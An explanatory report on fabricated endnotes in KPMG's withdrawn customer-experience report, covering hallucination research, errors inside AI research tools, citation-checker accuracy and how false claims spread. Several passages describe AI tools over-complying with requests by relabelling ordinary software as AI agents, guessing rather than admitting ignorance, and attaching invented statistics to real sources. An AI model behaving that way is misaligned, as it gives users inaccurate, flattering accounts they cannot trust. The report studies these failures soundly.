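In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. It learns patterns from that text but doesn't keep a catalogue of sources to look up. Famous papers appear in so many reference lists that the model can reproduce their details almost exactly. For an obscure paper, it relies mostly on general patterns, such as which surnames are common in the field and how titles in the field are usually worded.

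Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis. One answer cited a nonexistent paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal and page numbers. The journal is real, two of the surnames belong to a real pair of co-authors, and a real 2005 article has a title that also begins "RFM and CLV".

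Niimi then had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Nineteen did not exist. For the other 81, the details were more accurate the more often a paper had been cited, and above about 1,000 citations they were nearly word-perfect. Niimi told the model to give exactly five papers and no explanation, which probably made the results worse, although it could leave a field blank if unsure.

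People rarely cite company press releases, so a model working from memory would have little chance of getting the titles of KPMG's sources right.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of these errors. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

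They begin by comparing two tasks, writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that writes only true statements must in effect be able to tell them from false ones. Their main inequality, in plain terms, is:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in judging

The sign means "at least roughly". In the judging task, half the statements are true and half are random errors, so a model that did no better than chance would get 50 percent wrong. By the inequality, its error rate in writing would then be near 100 percent. The exact version subtracts two terms that are usually small. One is the number of acceptable answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for a birthday because 364 dates are wrong. The other measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training data.

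Some facts follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as spelling. Birthdays do not, and for facts like these Kalai and colleagues derive a second rule:

hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many never appear at all. Similarly, a naturalist who sees many species only once probably has many more still to find. The title of an obscure web page is like a birthday in that nobody can work it out from general knowledge.

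After pretraining, companies train their models further to make them more reliable. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed in their 2025 paper give no credit for "I don't know".

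In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. But o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer. They propose telling models the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

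The inequalities apply to models that have only been pretrained, while the public mostly uses models with further training. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit and note that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Their mathematics therefore explains where the errors start but does not predict how many a finished product will make.

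The rule about rare facts also cannot explain why a research tool with the right page open would write a different title, because the tool does not need to remember the title. The argument about guessing applies better, because a research tool also has to either guess or report that it found nothing.

### Kinds of false reference

Researchers have classified the false references that reach published work. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 that GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference:

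| Ansari's category | Number | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | The authors, title and publication details are all invented, as in an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | Real and false details are mixed, such as the authors of a real paper with the wrong title and page numbers |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | The link or identifier leads to a different paper |
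| Placeholder hallucination | 2 | A blank remains unfilled, such as "Firstname Lastname" |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | The title suits the field but does not exist |

The categories overlap, since a wholly invented reference usually has a title that suits the field. Ansari coded all 100 references alone and gave each a main and a secondary category. He emphasizes that every one showed more than one kind of error, but this may partly reflect the coding method.

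GPTZero matched most of the references in KPMG's list to real pages, so partial corruption is the closest category, whereas two-thirds of the NeurIPS references were total fabrications. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that when a model cites a real paper, the title is usually the most accurate part, but in KPMG's list the title was the part most often wrong. This pattern fits a tool describing a page better than a model recalling a reference, though the comparison is loose because those studies looked at academic papers.

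A model can also repeat somebody else's mistake. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an earlier paper that contained the same false entry. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) warns that authors may pick up false entries from Google Scholar or reference-management software, so a false reference alone does not prove that its author used AI.

### Inside an AI research tool

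Most research tools divide the work among several components, each running a language model. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines tools in which one component summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third assembles the report. The third component may never receive the original pages. The paper compares the process to a game of telephone.

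An error can enter at any step:

1. The tool turns the user's request into search queries. If the user asks for AI agents at Austrian energy companies, the queries will probably contain those words, and so will many of the results.
2. It chooses pages to read. A marketing blog may match the query better than a company's own technical documents. GPTZero thought a human researcher unlikely to have chosen KPMG's source on Mercedes-Benz.
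3. It summarises each page and leaves things out. "Verbund's venture capital unit has invested in Qurrent, which makes an AI platform" might become "Verbund, Qurrent, AI energy platform".
4. It combines the summaries into a case study. From a note like that one, it could easily conclude that Verbund uses the platform.
5. It writes the reference list. Software that copies the title from the page will get it right, but a language model working from notes may write a description instead.

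KPMG's endnote on Singapore Airlines illustrates the last error. It gives the title as "AI-powered Collaboration for Enhanced CX", where CX means customer experience. The closest real headline begins "Singapore Airlines And OpenAI Partner To Enhance Customer Experience". "Partner" has become "Collaboration" and "Enhance Customer Experience" has become "Enhanced CX", so the endnote summarises the headline instead of quoting it.

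Hirsch and colleagues measured where such errors arise in three open-source tools, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They gave each tool 20 research requests and sampled sentences from every component. They then checked whether the component's input supported each sentence and whether the sentence had the right citation.

Components that summarised one page at a time made fewer mistakes than one that summarised all the pages from a search together. The one-page summaries had mistakes in about 1 percent of sentences in MS-Agent and 15 percent in TrajectoryKit, while AI-Q's combined summaries had mistakes in 62 percent. The tools ran on different models, so combining pages may not explain the whole gap.

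The component that assembled AI-Q's reports introduced 85 percent of the errors in them. About 70 percent of that component's errors were missing or incomplete citations, or statements that relied on uncited notes. The rest were hallucinations, which Hirsch and colleagues define as statements that the component's inputs do not support. MS-Agent sometimes cited its internal notes instead of the web pages behind them. TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model, repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources.

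A language model did the checking, and it chose the same label as human reviewers for 76 percent of 50 sampled sentences. The percentages are therefore rough, but they show that access to the sources does not prevent these errors.

### Over-compliance

GPTZero suspects that a research tool "over-complied" with a request for examples of agentic AI. Suppose someone asks for three Japanese companies that use AI agents, assuming that three exist and that the tool can find them. The honest answer might be that one company uses agents, another plans to, and a third has an ordinary booking app. A tool that over-complies describes all three as using agents.

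Training encourages this. Companies train models to follow instructions and be helpful, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that this also makes them sycophantic, or inclined to agree with users rather than contradict them. Most tests also penalise the answer "I don't know", and reporting that there are no good examples is a kind of "I don't know".

An over-compliant tool can relabel a real company or project instead of inventing one, and the word "agent" makes this easy because it has no fixed definition. The result would resemble much of KPMG's country section, which described real software projects as AI agents and added "AI" to titles that had not contained it.

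This explanation is plausible, but the citation studies described here did not test it. A direct test would be to ask the same tool how JR East uses technology, separately ask it for examples of JR East's AI agents, and compare the answers. A consultant who needs an example for every country might also overstate what a source shows without using AI.

### How often research tools get citations wrong

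Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. The researchers work for PwC in the United States, a rival of KPMG. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. The researchers then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the models:

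| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

These links nearly always lead to a working page, usually on the right topic, but the page often doesn't support the claim. KPMG's report has a similar problem of citing related pages that don't support its claims.

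When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool actions, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have more sources to combine, which fits what Hirsch and colleagues found.

The test may be too harsh in treating a citation as support for all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, because a model can lose marks for claims that the citation was not meant to support. A language model judged whether the citations supported the claims, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

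In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted a web address as hallucinated, meaning it had probably never existed, if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy. Across ten older models and tools, the rate of hallucinated addresses ranged from 3 to 13 percent. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

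Dedicated research tools did worse on average than chatbots with web search, at 10.7 percent compared with 4.8 percent. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research raised the research tools' average, because it supplied nearly three-quarters of their addresses and had the highest rate, 13.3 percent. OpenAI's research tool had a rate of 3.5 percent, lower than most of the chatbots'.

Newer models are not always better at citing. In the PwC test, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. On a different benchmark, covered in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the average hallucination rate fell from 72 percent for GPT-5 to 54 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Companies have since released stronger models that none of these studies tested.

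The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. A tool could therefore score well on existing tests by accurately citing a company's exaggerated press release.

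## How sure can one be that AI caused the errors?

AI probably caused most of the errors, but the public evidence is indirect. KPMG has not said publicly whether its staff used an AI tool, or which one. The evidence consists of the pattern of mistakes in the endnotes and AI-detection results for five case studies, and nearly all of it comes from GPTZero. The evidence that KPMG made false claims is much stronger.

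### What KPMG has said

KPMG told the Financial Times that it expects its people to follow its guidelines on using AI responsibly. Going Concern took this as confirmation "that there's something to these accusations". That reads too much into the statement, because a press officer asked about AI hallucinations would probably mention the company's AI policy whether or not AI had caused the errors.

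In a similar case, according to Fortune (2025), Deloitte disclosed in the revised version of a report for the Australian government that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. KPMG has made no such disclosure. The endnotes in its report also contain no web addresses, so they lack the kind of clue found in a PwC report, which included a ChatGPT address.

Constantin mentions that KPMG agreed in 2026 to give its 276,000 staff access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Total Experience* was already out by then, so the agreement isn't evidence that Claude helped write it.

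Some journalists treated AI use as fact, but they were relying on what GPTZero had told the Financial Times. The newspaper itself was more careful, writing that the case studies "appear to have been based on AI hallucinations" (quoted in One Foot Tsunami's *Excellence, Redefined*, 2026).

### The errors in the endnotes

GPTZero argues that the mistakes are typical of language models and occur throughout the list. It thinks a person would not repeatedly duplicate information within a reference, give an article's subject as its author, or paraphrase titles.

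The repeated name is weak evidence of AI use. Endnote 2 lists the Australian company Intellihub as both author and publisher, but a person filling in a template might do the same for a page on a company's own website. Reference software that stores author and publisher in separate fields can also print the same name twice.

Listing a source's subject as its author, as endnote 9 does with BNP Paribas, is not much better evidence of AI use, because a consultant who files notes by company could easily make the same mistake.

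The incorrect titles are harder to explain without AI. Reference software usually copies a title from the web page, so it tends to get the title right even when it misses the author or date. A person copying by hand might misspell a title or cut it short, but is unlikely to write a new one. Translation could explain a few mismatches, since the closest pages for endnotes 4 and 22 are in German and Spanish, but nearly all the other real titles that GPTZero lists are in English.

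People could still have made these errors without AI. A consultant might have described each source in a few words, and a colleague might later have turned those notes into endnotes without reopening the pages, which would produce paraphrased titles throughout the list. The consistency of the errors therefore suggests that most of the endnotes went through the same process, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program carried it out.

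The wording of the titles makes it more likely that a program wrote them. Many read like finished headlines, such as "AI in Retail Ecosystems: Digital Innovation Insights" for the page about Uniqlo. Someone making a quick note would more naturally write "Uniqlo digital strategy".

The number of errors also matters, because a single bad reference can come about in many ways, while 27 rewritten titles in one list probably have a common cause. Marcus and Oransky, writing for the research-integrity news site Retraction Watch, described one invented reference in an August 2023 KPMG report for an Australian government agency. It credited the two of them, among others, with a book chapter they had not written. They checked about 20 of the other references, found that all existed, and called the mistake "a single error of unclear provenance". KPMG never explained it to them.

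AI could also have written the references without writing the claims. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, quotes the conference's board on how some of the false references in its papers might have arisen. Authors may have given an LLM "a partial description of a citation" and asked it for a formatted reference. If a KPMG consultant did this with rough notes, AI caused the wrong titles but not the false statement about UBS.

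### Endnotes 32 to 40

Nine of the endnotes, unlike the rest, have quotation marks around their titles, and these nine are also more accurate. GPTZero rated four of them "Exist" and none "Hallucination". Of the other 36, it rated one "Exist" and 16 "Hallucination". GPTZero suspects that either a more accurate tool produced the nine or a person edited them.

Of the nine endnotes, three are for Slovakia, three for Switzerland and three for Türkiye. This suggests that someone prepared the references for those countries separately, since an editor tidying the whole list would probably have changed the others as well. It also weakens the defence that KPMG's house style called for descriptions instead of titles, because at least one contributor gave real titles.

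The claims attached to these endnotes were no better supported than the rest. GPTZero could rate five of them and found full support for only one. Two of the unsupported claims were those about UBS and Swiss Federal Railways. If someone corrected these references, they did not also correct the text that the references were meant to support.

### The AI Detector's results

GPTZero also ran its AI Detector on two Austrian case studies, including the one about Verbund, and three Japanese ones, including the one about JR East. The tool rated all five as likely AI-generated. GPTZero's article gives no scores in its text and reports no results for case studies from other countries, so readers cannot tell whether these five were typical.

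GPTZero trained the detector on a large collection of human and AI writing, mostly English prose, according to its FAQ. The detector looks for differences in style, which are not directly connected to whether a sentence is true. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) considers text detectors unsuitable for checking references because the detectors do not look up whether a source exists.

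GPTZero advertises 99.9 percent accuracy for its text detection. Some outside evidence suggests that such detectors can keep false alarms rare. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes a test of one detector on more than 10,000 peer reviews from 2022, before most people had access to generative AI. The detector marked none as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent.

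That figure may not apply to KPMG's report. Its case studies are usually one paragraph each, and consulting firms write in a formulaic style that a detector could mistake for AI writing. The 2022 reviews also cannot show how much AI writing a detector misses.

Conferences differ on how far to trust AI detectors. After running their own checks for false alarms, the NeurIPS organisers used a detector made by the company Pangram to reject 178 submissions to the conference's 2026 position paper track, 18.4 percent of the total. They planned to ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. ICLR, another large AI conference, has said it will not base decisions on detectors alone.

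False references and AI-written prose do not always occur together. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that about half of the NeurIPS papers with hallucinated citations were probably AI-generated or made heavy use of AI. The Verbund and JR East case studies in KPMG's report have both false references and AI-written prose, which makes AI use more likely than either would alone, although GPTZero is the source for both findings.

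### How Hallucination Check works

Shmatko and Esau divide the citation checker's work into five stages:

1. **Extraction.** The tool finds the references in a document and splits each one into parts, such as author, title and date.
2. **Sorting.** It sets aside references that nobody could check online, such as private letters.
3. **Searching.** It looks for each remaining source in GPTZero's own database, in bibliographic services and on the open web, then keeps the closest candidates.
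4. **Matching.** It compares the reference with each candidate part by part, using meaning as well as spelling. *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are the same book, for example, but changing one word in *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* could give the title of a different one.
5. **Classification.** Fixed rules turn the results into one of five labels: "exist", "exist with minor issues", "fake", "unknown" or "unsure".

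In GPTZero's investigations, a person then reviews the results and decides whether a label such as "fake" is fair.

This process does not identify who or what wrote a reference. Shmatko and Esau write that a scan "provides evidence; it is not an oracle", and accept that the tool cannot guarantee that a flagged citation is an AI hallucination.

### False alarms

GPTZero claims that its tool catches 99 in 100 fake references, but the tool caught a smaller share in the company's own published test. Shmatko and Esau chose 98 references that were hard to check, 52 of them fake. The tool caught 49 of the 52, or 94 percent, and labelled two real ones as fake. It might well do better on ordinary references.

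They also tested 419 sound references from peer-reviewed papers. The tool wrongly labeled two of them (0.5 percent) as fake, only partly matched another 26, and failed to find two others. The rate of false alarms could be higher for notes as short as KPMG's.

Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many of them. Suppose a checker examines 10,000 references, 1 percent of them fabricated. It catches 99 percent of the fabricated ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. The 1 and 5 percent figures are invented for illustration.

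| | Fabricated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 495 | 594 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,405 | 9,406 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five of every six flags would be wrong, because sound references far outnumber fabricated ones. A false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent would produce about 50 false alarms, and two-thirds of the flags would be right. Someone would still have to check each flag by hand.

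Random false alarms cannot explain the KPMG result. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, Hallucination Check would flag about two references in a sound list of 45, but it flagged most of KPMG's list. However, KPMG's condensed style could have led the tool to flag many sound references for the same reason. The GPTZero expert's search for the real pages is therefore better evidence than the number of flags.

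### Independent tests of citation checkers

Badalova and Mayr tested five freely available checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems with 33.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
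| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the most cautious checker wrongly flagged 28 percent of the sound references and missed nearly half of the bad ones. Some of these errors happened because the tools misread references in PDF files or searched databases that lacked the source. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ran a larger test, mostly of language models judging references without looking anything up. The checkers wrongly flagged between 4 and 70 percent of sound references. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 48 percent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the sound ones, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92 percent and wrongly flagged 16 percent. If 2 percent of references are bad, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference,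 only about 16 percent of the best independent checker's flags would be right.

With access to databases, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught 97 percent of the bad references, up from 84 percent, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41 to 48 percent. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from some databases.

Kim and colleagues also found that the ranking of the checkers depends on how a hallucination is defined, including whether a real work cited with the wrong details counts as one. Most of KPMG's endnotes are of that kind.

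*Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the AtomGPT reference checker on 100 NeurIPS citations that GPTZero had confirmed as hallucinated. The tool rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and six as real. This gives some outside support to GPTZero's verdicts, but the test included no accurate references, and the tool might have flagged many of those too.

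None of these studies tested Hallucination Check. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, notes that many such tools are proprietary, so outsiders cannot reproduce their results. Tian told Goldman that ICLR had hired GPTZero to check submissions. In its review of the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) reported that its automated checker had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it had flagged foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. The checker searched bibliographic databases and the web, which would fit Hallucination Check but also other tools. At least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references.

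### GPTZero's commercial interest

GPTZero gains customers when it finds hallucinations in a famous company's work, and it promotes those findings. Before the KPMG case, a communications firm working for GPTZero sent journalists a press release with the subject line "EY report was 72% AI-generated, investigation reveals", according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. GPTZero also used its findings about a Deloitte report in an advertisement, saying its citation check "would have saved ~$5000 per citation".

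This interest could affect which results GPTZero publishes and how it describes them. The company gains from a broad definition of "hallucination" and from a headline figure of 40 fake titles when its own table supports 27. It also has little reason to publicise a passage that its AI Detector rates as human-written.

It could not easily have distorted the comparison of titles, because a reader who distrusts the company's labels can open the real pages and see that the titles differ.

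International Accounting Bulletin wrote that the Financial Times had verified GPTZero's findings, but this is only partly right. UBS can say whether it uses AI agents in compliance monitoring, but it cannot know how KPMG came to write that it does.

### How confident to be

KPMG almost certainly made false claims. UBS and Swiss Federal Railways know what systems they run, and UBS, which advertises its use of AI, has little reason to deny having more of it. The other claims that GPTZero marked as unsupported are less certain to be false, since a claim can be true even if its footnote does not support it.

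AI very likely produced many of the wrong titles. People rewriting notes by hand could also have produced them, but that is a less natural explanation for so many polished headlines that match no real page.

AI also probably wrote or embellished some of the false claims, though the evidence for this is weaker. It consists mainly of the AI Detector's results and the report's repeated descriptions of ordinary software as "AI agents", which an eager consultant could also have written. GPTZero's more specific account, in which a research tool exaggerated its findings to satisfy a request for examples, fits the errors well, but no public evidence confirms it. KPMG could settle much of this by publishing the report's drafts and any records of the AI tools its staff used.

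## How did KPMG respond, and how far had the claims spread?

KPMG took the report down, opened an investigation and said it expects its people to check their work when they use AI. By then, trade publications had repeated parts of the report, including a disputed case study about Octopus Energy, and GPTZero had found ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report. There is much less evidence that the false claims harmed anyone.

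### KPMG's statement

A spokesman for KPMG International told the Financial Times (article on Swissinfo) that the firm "takes the accuracy and integrity of its published content seriously". He said KPMG had removed the report from websites while investigating how it came to be published. He added that KPMG expects its people to follow its guidelines on AI, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". In the reported remarks, he did not admit that any claim was false or confirm that anyone had used AI.

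The newspaper wrote that KPMG had pulled the report from "some of its websites". International Accounting Bulletin and The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* left out "some", which makes the removal sound complete. KPMG's national firms had published their own editions, so one firm could delete its copy while another's stayed online. KPMG may have removed the remaining copies later.

UBS had said only that it would ask KPMG to remove the claims about the bank. KPMG withdrew the whole document, including the consumer rankings, which GPTZero had not challenged. KPMG could have reissued the rankings without the case studies, but the spokesman did not mention a corrected edition.

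The statement also gave few details about the investigation. KPMG did not name the people who wrote or approved the case studies, or say whether anyone would face discipline. It set no end date and did not promise to publish the results. In mid-June, People Matters was still awaiting the outcome. The results could show whether staff broke KPMG's rules or nobody was responsible for checking a marketing report's endnotes.

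A client can press a firm to correct its work. When Marcus and Oransky found the invented reference in KPMG's 2023 report, commissioned by an Australian agency, the agency told them it would "work with KPMG to correct the report". The agency had its own reasons to want it fixed. *Total Experience* had no client, so KPMG alone decided whether to correct it, delete it or explain what had happened.

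### KPMG's rules on AI

*Total Experience* itself told companies to keep a human in the loop, so the rule the spokesman described was not new. It is unclear how KPMG applied that rule to its own marketing, such as whether an editor had to open each source before publication or could assume the writers had done so.

KPMG's American firm has since publicised a different kind of safeguard, a certification called AIUC-1. On 27 August 2026, it announced that aIQ Capture, an agentic AI platform it had developed, had earned the certification (KPMG, 2026). The platform went through more than 900 technical tests covering risks including hallucinations and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to trick an AI system.

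The certification has no known connection with *Total Experience*. It covers one product, and testing a product cannot show whether consultants open the sources before publishing a report. If KPMG's staff copied unchecked claims from a research tool, as GPTZero suspects, certifying a different tool would not have stopped them.

### How news reports changed the response

Business Today, an Indian magazine, relied on the Financial Times for its account but changed several details:

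| Detail | Financial Times | Business Today |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for removal | UBS said it would ask KPMG to remove the claims | UBS, the NHS, SBB and TfL all asked for removal |
| Reply from NHS Greater Manchester | KPMG's claim "doesn't really align" with the press release | The claim "doesn't really align" with reality |
| One task KPMG gave the NHS's AI agents | Sorting patients by urgency | Organising patient records |
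| KPMG's AI guidelines | KPMG expects its people to follow them | Employees may have breached them |

The change to the NHS reply turned a complaint about a source into a denial of the claim. The last change made a possible finding of KPMG's investigation sound like something KPMG had already suggested. Business Today may have had its own contact at the firm, but the only sentence it quoted in full also appears in the Financial Times and does not mention a breach.

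The Next Web's headline also went too far in saying that UBS, the NHS and others had called KPMG's claims about them "made up". None of the four replies in the Financial Times accused KPMG of inventing anything. UBS came closest with "factually incorrect", but a claim can be incorrect because someone misread a source.

### Where the report's claims went

KPMG's own firms spread the report first. The Peruvian firm put an English executive summary on its website, and in December 2025 the Taiwanese firm published one in Chinese, which opened with the report's main argument that agentic AI was arriving quickly. The same month, *Global Customer Experience Excellence (CEE) 2025-2026*, an article by Yip for KPMG China, summarised the report on Mondaq, which republishes articles by professional firms. Removing the report from KPMG's websites would not remove Yip's article from Mondaq.

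People in several countries therefore worked with the report after KPMG published it, and any of them could have noticed a problem. But they may have had little reason to look, since a national firm would normally expect the global team to have checked its own work.

GPTZero lists four publications outside KPMG that covered the report: the trade publications CXM, CX Dive and Mi3, and "a major Czech newspaper". It says such stories repeated KPMG's claims, including the 55 percent statistic about chief executives. At least two more trade articles used the report: CX Today's *Modernising the Contact Center for Always On CX* and Outsource Accelerator's *Contact centers embrace ‘Total Experience’ in AI-driven CX shift*. Both apply it to round-the-clock contact centres, so one may have drawn on the other.

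The table gives examples of what four of these publications repeated. CX Dive appears under its full name, Customer Experience Dive.

| Publication | What it repeated | Problem with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| CXM | AI agents on Octopus Energy's Kraken platform manage billing and adjust appliances | GPTZero says KPMG wrongly described Kraken as working at household level |
| Customer Experience Dive | 55 percent of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority | The figure does not match KPMG's CEO Outlook survey |
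| Customer Experience Dive | Customer experience improved in all markets and sectors | KPMG's own table shows a fall in Türkiye |
| Outsource Accelerator | Companies using agentic AI are improving their responsiveness and personalisation | KPMG surveyed consumers, who cannot see what software a company runs |
| CX Today | Personalisation and integrity matter most for commercial results | None known; GPTZero did not examine the survey findings |

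Only the Kraken claim comes from one of the 45 footnoted passages, and none of the five claims is about UBS, SBB, TfL or the NHS. The Mi3 and Czech articles may have repeated other case studies, but GPTZero does not say which claims appeared in which story.

Unlike Customer Experience Dive, CXM noticed the weaker scores in KPMG's table. But it had no such table for Kraken, so it quoted KPMG's description in full.

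CXM put the Kraken passage in quotation marks, so its readers could see that the words were KPMG's. Customer Experience Dive stated as fact that the American grocer H-E-B uses AI to predict what each store should stock, in a paragraph that does not mention KPMG. The claim probably came from KPMG's case study of H-E-B, which has no footnotes. It may well be true, but a reader who later heard about the withdrawal would have no reason to doubt that paragraph in particular.

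Stored copies show that neither publication had added a correction by 9 July 2026, four weeks after KPMG began removing the report. CXM's text matches a copy from December 2025. Nobody had the job of telling the editors, so unless KPMG or a reader contacted them, they may not have connected the news with a short article from the previous autumn.

### Why deleting a report does not remove its claims

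A search engine searches an index of stored text rather than the live web. A program called a crawler builds the index by visiting pages and copying their text. When a publisher deletes a page, the stored text stays in the index until the crawler returns, finds the page gone and drops the entry. Some indexes are slow to drop deleted pages, and others are designed to keep old copies.

In December 2026, six months after the withdrawal, a search index still returned text from the Belgian edition of the report, KPMG's *Global Customer Experience Excellence 2025–2026* (2025), using a copy stored in November 2025. KPMG may no longer host the file, but someone who finds the text this way may see no sign that KPMG has withdrawn it. Academic journals usually avoid this problem by leaving a retracted paper online with a prominent notice.

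AI systems can draw on a deleted report in two ways. A chatbot with web search may retrieve the old text from an index, or find an article that quotes it, such as CXM's. A chatbot without search relies on what its model learned in training, and if the training data included the report, deleting the web page does not change the model. The developer can leave the report out of the next model's training data, but only if someone knows it is unreliable and can find all the copies.

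EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* raises the possibility that models have trained on such reports. There is no public evidence that any model learned KPMG's false claims. Models are more likely to learn a short statistic that many websites repeat, such as the 55 percent figure, than a paragraph about a Slovak bus company.

GPTZero argues that reports by prestigious firms rank highly in search results and in the searches that AI tools run. It links to one conversation with ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking and one with Gemini 3.5 Thinking as evidence that chatbots were citing the KPMG report. Its article doesn't quote the questions or the answers.

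Two conversations show that chatbots can cite the report, but not how often they do. The wording of the question also matters, because a chatbot asked for KPMG's views on customer experience should find KPMG's report. GPTZero published the links only a day after KPMG began removing the report, so the conversations are little evidence of what chatbots did afterwards. A better test would be to ask several chatbots a neutral question many times, such as whether UBS uses AI agents to monitor compliance, then count how many answers repeat KPMG's claim and how many of those name KPMG as the source.

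### Second-hand hallucinations

GPTZero's Edward Tian told the Financial Times that error-filled reports by the Big Four "poison the well of information". Tian said people regard these firms as highly credible, so a firm that relies on false information "increases the risk of second-hand hallucinations". The Decoder explains that both people and AI systems reuse such reports.

A second-hand hallucination is an AI-generated false claim that a person or another AI system repeats from a published source. This can happen even when the source is cited accurately. Suppose a chatbot writes that, according to KPMG, UBS uses AI agents in compliance monitoring, and links to the report. The report exists and contains the claim, so checking the citation against it would not reveal the error. A reader would have to follow KPMG's footnote to the *FinTech Magazine* article or ask UBS. Deleting the report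 also removes the footnote, which makes the claim harder to trace to the article.

Among the examples in the table, the Kraken passage in CXM is the most likely second-hand hallucination, but this is uncertain because GPTZero found partial support for KPMG's claim and nobody has confirmed that AI wrote it. The 55 percent figure, which GPTZero singles out, is less likely to be one because it may be correct. If it is, the publications that repeated it spread a poorly sourced statistic, not a hallucination.

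### Has anyone come to harm?

According to the OECD's incident monitor, AI "directly led to harm in the form of misinformation dissemination". The entry also lists reputational harm to KPMG and the organisations in the report. By that standard, publishing a false claim is harmful even if nobody acts on it.

The damage to KPMG's reputation is clear from the headlines. The only evidence of harm to the other organisations is that four of them disputed what KPMG had written. UBS responded after the Financial Times alerted it, which suggests that the passage had caused the bank no noticeable trouble in seven months. KPMG had also overstated how advanced these organisations were, which is less likely to hurt them than an accusation. It could still cause problems if, for instance, SBB's passengers expected a booking service that did not exist.

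EMARKETER, which advises marketers, warns that companies repeating bad data can set off "a cascade of bad decisions, wasted ad spend, and broken trust", but it does not name a company that this has happened to. Such harm would be hard to detect. A bank that bought an AI system partly because UBS seemed to have one would have little reason to say so, and might not remember where it had read about UBS.

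## How does the case compare with those at other consulting firms?

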